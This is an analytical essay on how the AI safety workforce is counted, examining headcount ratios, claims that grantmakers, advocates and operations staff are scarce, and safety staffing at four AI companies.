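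A reader asked why the foundation didn't hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but would rather leave a post empty than hire below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce too. Others found this hard to accept if the alternative was to leave millions of dollars unspent. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), the foundation puts an unusual amount of effort into finding and evaluating candidates. But even with a careful process, the foundation can't know how well the people it rejected would have done.

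Alexander also questioned whether grantmaking needed so many people. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary grantmakers distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation, and he named five organisations that could make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money, such as wanting other funders or waiting for the foundation to review it. He also expected most of the new staff time, at least on his team, to go into strategy and finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, replied in effect that the value of extra grantmakers then depends on how well that work succeeds, and that he hadn't seen enough evidence to be confident.

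Coefficient Giving reports that it has since shortened its grant investigations and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The number of grantmakers it needs therefore depends partly on its own procedures. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. It was trying to hire several recruiters that summer and offered $5,000 to anyone whose referral led to a hire. It still describes staff time as the main limit on its work, and it especially wants experienced people who can set strategy and build new programmes.

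## What each count implies for claims of neglect and talent shortage

Many arguments about neglect and shortages in AI safety rest on headcounts rather than evidence from employers. Someone divides the number of workers in one group by the number in another and concludes that the smaller group needs more people. The result depends on who is counted in each group, and there is a good case for each of the three boundaries.

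### The case for each boundary

A technical-only count has the clearest definition, which is one reason McAleese trusted his technical figure more in 2022. Capabilities researchers, who work on making AI systems more powerful, are also an obvious comparison group. Both groups train models, run experiments and need expensive computers, and an engineer can move from one to the other, so the ratio between them shows roughly how people with the same skills divide their effort. Adding lobbyists to the safety side would make the comparison uneven unless AI companies' lobbyists were counted on the other side.

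A direct-work count suits people who think policy and public pressure reduce risk in their own right. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, holds this view. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, he calls for more people to hold AI companies to account and says a modest amount of such work has already achieved a lot. He thinks it works partly because the companies fear losing staff who come to see them as the bad guys.

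One of his examples is a draft federal bill that, by his account, Anthropic had been quietly promoting. The draft would let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. The order would expire after 45 days. If the wording of a law determines whether anyone can stop a dangerous training run, the people who get that wording changed are reducing risk directly, and a count of only technical roles leaves them out.

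Wiblin's own list doesn't fit the direct-work boundary well, though. It includes investigative journalists, whose work 80,000 Hours classed as a complementary role in 2022, and company employees who object to a decision or resign over it. An engineer who builds products for three years and then spends a week exposing a safety failure might do a great deal of good but would add almost nothing to an FTE total.

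A whole-workforce count is the right one for estimating what the field costs and what it needs to grow. Suppose a funder wants to add 100 direct workers. At Hilton's ratio of 1.8 supporting staff per direct worker, the funder would have to pay 280 salaries. At the ratio of 0.8 found at Coefficient Giving, it would have to pay 180. A budget based on a direct-work count would cover only 100 of those salaries.

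Some supporting staff also determine how many direct workers there are. 80,000 Hours argues that without grantmakers, AI safety would be a fraction of its present size. Many of the people governments hired when setting up AI safety institutes had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships or research programmes. A count that excludes the staff of those programmes leaves out part of the work needed to produce those hires. But the whole-workforce total is a poor measure of neglect, because an institute that hires two accountants raises the total without necessarily doing more research.

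### One hundred researchers against 100,000

McAleese wanted to know the field's size because, as he put it, the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected it is. In a simple version of this rule, the next worker is worth 1/N, where N is the number of people already working in the area. By Hilton's figures for 2022, counting the whole workforce (1,200) instead of only technical workers (300) would make the next worker worth a quarter as much.

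Counting more or fewer roles as AI safety work doesn't change what the next worker can achieve. Existing workers make the next one less valuable only if they could do each other's jobs, so neglect has to be judged role by role. If 600 researchers have already run the most promising experiments, the next researcher has to choose from what remains. But those 600 haven't used up the most promising meetings with legislators, so they don't make the next lobbyist less valuable.

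Benjamin Todd made the best-known comparison with capabilities research in a 2022 Twitter thread responding to the claim that AI safety was saturated. He compared about 100 safety researchers, up from about 30 in 2017, with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities. His later figure of 300 technical researchers reduces the ratio of capabilities to safety workers by two thirds.

McAleese disputed the other side of the comparison. He would call people capabilities researchers only if they push the state of the art forward, so his own estimate was "far lower" than 100,000. He didn't give a number, but he was almost certain that capabilities researchers still outnumbered safety researchers. Taking 10,000 purely as an illustration:

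- Todd's thread: 100 against 100,000, or 1 to 1,000
- Todd's later figure: 300 against 100,000, or 1 to 333
- A stricter definition of capabilities research: 300 against 10,000, or 1 to 33

Todd's 100 also covered only dedicated safety groups, while his 100,000 seems to cover AI research in general. The larger count would probably include a professor who improves medical image recognition, even if she has never worked on a frontier model. If it is defined that loosely, the safety count should include academics whose work is partly relevant to safety, as Leech's did.

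Safety researchers are a small minority on any of these definitions, so Todd's reply to the claim of saturation holds up. The exact ratio matters less than it seems to, because the 1/N rule doesn't include the number of capabilities researchers. That number matters only if safety research has to keep pace with capabilities research, which is a separate claim about how the two interact. The figure of 100 is also out of date, since McAleese counted about 600 technical FTEs in 2025.

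### Safety staff at four AI companies

Olson made a newer comparison in her March 2026 column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* She reports that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, work full time on making AI safe and trustworthy.

The companies had declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It counted broadly, including people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Some of the 373 may therefore not be employees. The total is three and a half times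 the 105 FTEs that McAleese listed at three of the four companies in 2025 (he had no row for xAI), though hiring since then could explain some of the difference.

Olson contrasts the safety staff with the money going into making AI systems more powerful. But the 11,000 include salespeople, recruiters, lawyers and accountants, most of whom don't make the systems more powerful. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 400 are researchers and engineers, and 40 of those 400 work on safety:

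- Safety researchers as a share of all employees: 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%
- Safety researchers as a share of research and engineering staff: 40 ÷ 400 = 10%

The first figure would fall if the company opened a large sales office, even if nobody left the safety team. The second shows how the company divides its technical effort.

If between 30% and 50% of the 11,000 worked in research and engineering, the 373 safety staff would be 7% to 11% of that group, or somewhat less excluding those who aren't researchers. That is two or three times Olson's share but still a small minority. Safety staff would make up half of the technical workforce only if the four companies together had no more than about 750 researchers and engineers, which is implausible, so her main point still holds after the correction.

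80,000 Hours' comparison with the Nature Conservancy may have the same flaw. The charity's figure covers its whole staff, so if the estimate for AI risks leaves out operations staff, the comparison makes AI safety look more neglected than it is.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic objected that safety was part of all its key teams' work, so the estimate of 119 people was materially too low. This could well be true if safety work is measured in FTEs. If 1,000 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would do 100 FTEs of safety work without adding anyone to a count of full-time safety staff. But outsiders can't check how the labs' engineers spend their time.

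Job titles could also make the number too high. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes an OpenAI advertisement, since taken down, for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" on its Intelligence and Investigations team. The hire would explain the company's safety work to the public and officials. Anthropic advertised for someone to tell business customers about the potential of safe AI, which sounds closer to sales. A search for profiles that mention safety might include both hires, which would raise the companies' share of safety staff without any more research or testing.

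Olson's column also contains evidence that a small team can matter a great deal. At DeepMind, a company of about 4,000 people, a core group of roughly a dozen did most of the work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize. One person was the primary author of the 84-page constitution that guides the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude. Olson uses both examples to show that companies put few people on the projects that bring them the most praise, but they are also a reason not to judge safety work by staff numbers alone. Safety researchers also need computing power. OpenAI promised one of its safety teams 20% of its computing power in 2023 but dissolved the team within a year, and a headcount might have shown only a few people leaving.

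### The dispute about grantmakers

In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch used a ratio to test the claim that AI safety is extremely short of grantmakers. He took about 50 grantmakers from Hazell's range, though he suspected the number was a bit higher, and extrapolated McAleese's total to about 1,400 FTEs, which gave 28 FTEs per grantmaker.

The table shows how much the ratio depends on both numbers. The columns use the lower end of Hazell's narrow estimate, Abramovitch's 50, and the upper end of Hazell's wider estimate.

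| Workers included | FTEs | Per grantmaker, if there are 30 | If there are 50 | If there are 90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical, 2025 | 600 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Technical and non-technical, 2025 | 1,100 | 37 | 22 | 12 |
| Abramovitch's extrapolation to 2026 | 1,400 | 47 | 28 | 16 |

The highest ratio is about seven times the lowest, so a writer could use these ratios to support almost any view. The figure of 1,400 is itself doubtful because it implies growth of about 44% a year. That is close to the growth between McAleese's published totals for 2022 and 2025, and changes in his definitions exaggerate that growth.

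Abramovitch thought even 28 per grantmaker was manageable. He assumed an average organisation has about ten FTEs, which is also the average in McAleese's 2025 tables, so each grantmaker would handle roughly three organisations. Many of their grants would be renewals, which he expected to need much less review. He also pointed out that people at AI companies and government bodies don't need grants. Removing the 110 FTEs at AI companies and the 135 at the three government bodies from McAleese's total leaves about 850, or 17 per grantmaker.

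Other readers gave reasons to expect a heavier workload. One noted that many grants go to individuals for short periods, so a grantmaker may spend a lot of time on each FTE. Another thought AI safety had few grantmakers per specialist compared with fields such as space technology, where a funder may have to assess a 75-page application. Nobody offered a measured ratio from another field. In a comment on Hazell's earlier essay, Austin had suggested a comparison with venture capital, but he didn't know whether 20 direct workers per grantmaker was high, low or about right.

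A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb, speaking personally, replied to Abramovitch that the ratio is weak evidence of whether grantmakers are scarce. In cb's view, the better comparison would be with people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Much of the foundation's work is finding such people and helping them start organisations. cb also said renewals can take longer than Abramovitch assumed, because grantmakers may help with plans and important hires.

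Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He said that if there were one grantmaker for every other worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should switch to direct work, so the ratio must be informative. He also objected that the pool of people who could work in the field might include almost everyone alive. And he suggested that if grantmakers can't find enough good projects to fund, perhaps some of them should start projects instead of hiring more grantmakers.

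He is right about the extreme case, but a ratio of 1 to 12 or 1 to 28 is far from it. cb's measure is more relevant because a grantmaker's value depends on which projects would otherwise go unfunded. But nobody has counted the people it refers to, so it can't yet confirm the shortage either.

Another difficulty, which Hazell had identified in his reply to Austin, is that the number of direct workers depends on the number of grantmakers. Suppose 50 grantmakers serve a field of 1,100, and funders hire ten more, each of whom brings 40 new people into the field. There are now 60 grantmakers for 1,500 workers, or one for every 25 workers instead of one for every 22. By this measure the shortage has got worse, even though the hiring did what the funders wanted.

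Aaron Scher, the commenter who wanted more evidence that searching for founders works, argued that the need for grantmakers depends on how much money and how many strong applicants there are. His four cases look like this:

| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong applicants | Some grantmakers needed to set priorities, but perhaps not many | Existing grantmakers can lower their standards; more could help screen out harmful projects |
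| Few strong applicants | Grantmakers should do direct work or raise money | Unclear: switch to direct work, or search for founders |

Scher wanted that evidence because he thought the present situation was closest to the case with plenty of money and few strong applicants. A reader added that lowering standards doesn't solve everything when there are many applicants, because legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, even if the grants are small. All four cases could occur in a field with 22 workers per grantmaker.

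Hazell's own experience is better evidence than the ratio. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long, mostly because there weren't enough staff to assess them. 80,000 Hours reports that the foundation once gave seed funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Catherine Brewer, who works there, thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the foundation had been slower or had fewer staff. These accounts come from people with an interest in the answer, and some unfunded proposals may have been bad ones that other funders were right to turn down. But the accounts describe what an additional grantmaker might change.

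The number of people with the job title "grantmaker" may also be the wrong thing to count. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, the people who are hard to find are "field strategists", who can work out what the field needs. They usually know AI safety well and already have important jobs, which they rarely want to leave. If a foundation hires one from a think tank, the number of grantmakers goes up by one but the number of strategists stays the same.

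### Carpenters and surveyors

Green-Lowe's claim that the field has too few advocates also starts from a ratio, his figure of 3.6 governance researchers per advocate in the United States. Unlike Abramovitch, he had a theory of what the ratio should be. He argued that the team doing the central task should nearly always be larger than the teams that help it, because a helper's value grows with the number of people helped.

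He illustrates this with a construction crew that has a year to build as many houses as possible on 300 acres. A full-time surveyor makes sense on a crew of 1,000, because better use of the land helps everyone else, but would be crazy on a crew of two, who will finish only a couple of houses and have land to spare. If a crew has one carpenter and five surveyors, one of the surveyors should learn carpentry. Even if training takes six months, that person will do more good in the remaining six months as a second carpenter than in a full year as a fifth surveyor.

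Green-Lowe ranks jobs by how directly they change AI companies' incentives. He places advocates just below officials and just above people who draft bills, followed by people who comment on proposals and then people who discuss policy questions in general. He would have perhaps 10% or 20% of the governance community draft policies and most of the rest work as advocates.

A simple formula shows why the argument works on its own terms. Let A be the number of advocates, R the number of researchers, and e the amount by which each researcher improves every advocate's work:

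influence = A × (1 + e × R)

Suppose there are A advocates and R researchers, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction e. Moving one person from research to advocacy then adds about 1 + eR to the total effect of advocacy and subtracts about eA. The best split is where these are equal, at A = R + 1/e, so advocates should outnumber researchers for any positive e. If each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective, the best division of Green-Lowe's 258 people is 179 advocates and 79 researchers, whereas he found 56 advocates and 202 researchers.

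The formula assumes that research affects the outcome only through these advocates. But officials, journalists and company staff may also read it and act on it. If U such people each have as much influence as one advocate, then:

influence = (A + U) × (1 + e × R)

The best split becomes A = R + 1/e − U. With 200 outside readers (U) and the same 1% (e), the best split is 79 advocates and 179 researchers. The numbers are invented, but they show that more than two researchers per advocate can be the right ratio if enough other people use the research.

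In a reply to a reader, Green-Lowe agreed that research could have enormous leverage if a million doctors and nurses might use the results. He thinks AI governance is different because few policymakers read a paper unless somebody brings it to them. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many people use governance research without an advocate's help, which staff lists and job titles can't show.

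His best evidence for more advocacy comes from his own meetings. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two months later, his group met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't directly see how a large language model reaches its answers. In April 2025, the director of a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Another advocate could fill such gaps without any new research. These are anecdotes from a lobbyist raising money for lobbying, but they are better evidence of the value of another advocate than the 3.6 to 1 ratio is.

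It is less clear that advocacy is the central task. If the goal is to build AI systems that behave as intended, technical researchers do the central work and advocates help them, for example by getting a law passed that makes companies use their methods. A legal duty to test models for dangerous behaviour achieves little if nobody knows how to test for it. Under Green-Lowe's staffing rule, the field should then have far more technical researchers than advocates, which is roughly what McAleese's tables show. Whether the workforce satisfies the rule therefore depends on which task is central.

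Policy research also has a stronger case than its position in Green-Lowe's ranking suggests. He argues that almost any AI law would be better than none, and that whether a bill passes depends more on news coverage and political support than on its exact quality. He may be right about what gets a bill passed, but its effects depend on the details. One of Wiblin's complaints about the draft federal bill is that it isn't clear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as "present or impending" and so justify a stop order. Finding such a problem is commentary on someone else's proposal, which Green-Lowe places three steps from the central task. Yet an advocate who hadn't seen the analysis might campaign for a law that makes dangerous training harder to stop.

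This means that the right ratio depends on what the researchers study and who uses the results. It doesn't show that the field needs 200 governance researchers, because many of them work on broader questions than the wording of a bill, and a sound analysis may well change nothing if nobody takes it to a legislator. Green-Lowe makes a similar point when he asks researchers who can't become advocates to write about specific policies, or to spend 5% of a project's time getting the finished paper to someone with the power to act on it. Doing so would make governance research more useful without changing the headcount.

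### What a bottleneck claim needs

Calling a role a talent bottleneck means claiming that progress is held back mainly by a shortage of people in it. If that is true, adding one person to the role should help more than adding one anywhere else. A headcount shows how many people already do the work, which may be a clue to the value of adding another but doesn't measure it. For example, there might be only ten specialists in an obscure kind of export law because the field has work for only ten.

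Austin calculated from Hazell's figures that each grantmaker was responsible for an average of about $10 million a year. lukeprog expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Neither figure alone measures the value of one more hire, because a new grantmaker who took over a colleague's grants could direct $30 million without changing where any of it went.

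If the money would otherwise have gone unspent for another year, as Muehlhauser expected, the hire mainly gets it to projects a year earlier. That could be worth a lot if dangerous AI systems are close, and much less if they are decades away. Its value also depends on how good the additional projects are. Hazell admits that nearly every part of the field is short of talent, so the sums that grantmakers control can't by themselves prove that the next person should go into grantmaking.

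Employers could provide more direct evidence of shortages by reporting their vacancy rates, how long posts take to fill, and whether they have to keep raising pay to attract suitable people. Each measure can mislead on its own. A foundation that would rather leave a post empty than lower its standards will report more vacancies than one that hires the runner-up. A slow selection process lengthens the time to fill a post even when good candidates are plentiful. Pay may hardly move at a small charity with a fixed budget, however badly it needs staff. But if posts in one role stay empty longer than posts in others and the salaries offered rise faster, that role probably has a real shortage.

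These measures can move in the opposite direction from a role's share of the workforce. Take operations staff in an imaginary field that grows by 60% in two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole workforce | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Operations staff | 100 | 144 |
| Operations share of the workforce | 10% | 9% |
| Operations posts, filled and unfilled | 125 | 150 |
| Unfilled operations posts | 25 | 6 |
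| Vacancy rate | 20% | 4% |
| Average time to fill a post | 6 months | 2 months |
| Rise in pay offered over the previous year | 15% | 3% |

In year 1, a fifth of operations posts are empty and employers bid against each other for the few experienced candidates. Over the next two years, several small organisations move into shared offices and outsource their payroll and legal work, so they need fewer new operations staff than their growth would suggest. Some also stop requiring applicants to know about AI safety and hire experienced managers from hospitals and universities. By year 3, employers can fill most posts within two months. Someone who looked only at the headcount would see the operations share fall from 10% to 9%, and might fund training for more operations staff when employers had nearly stopped looking for them.
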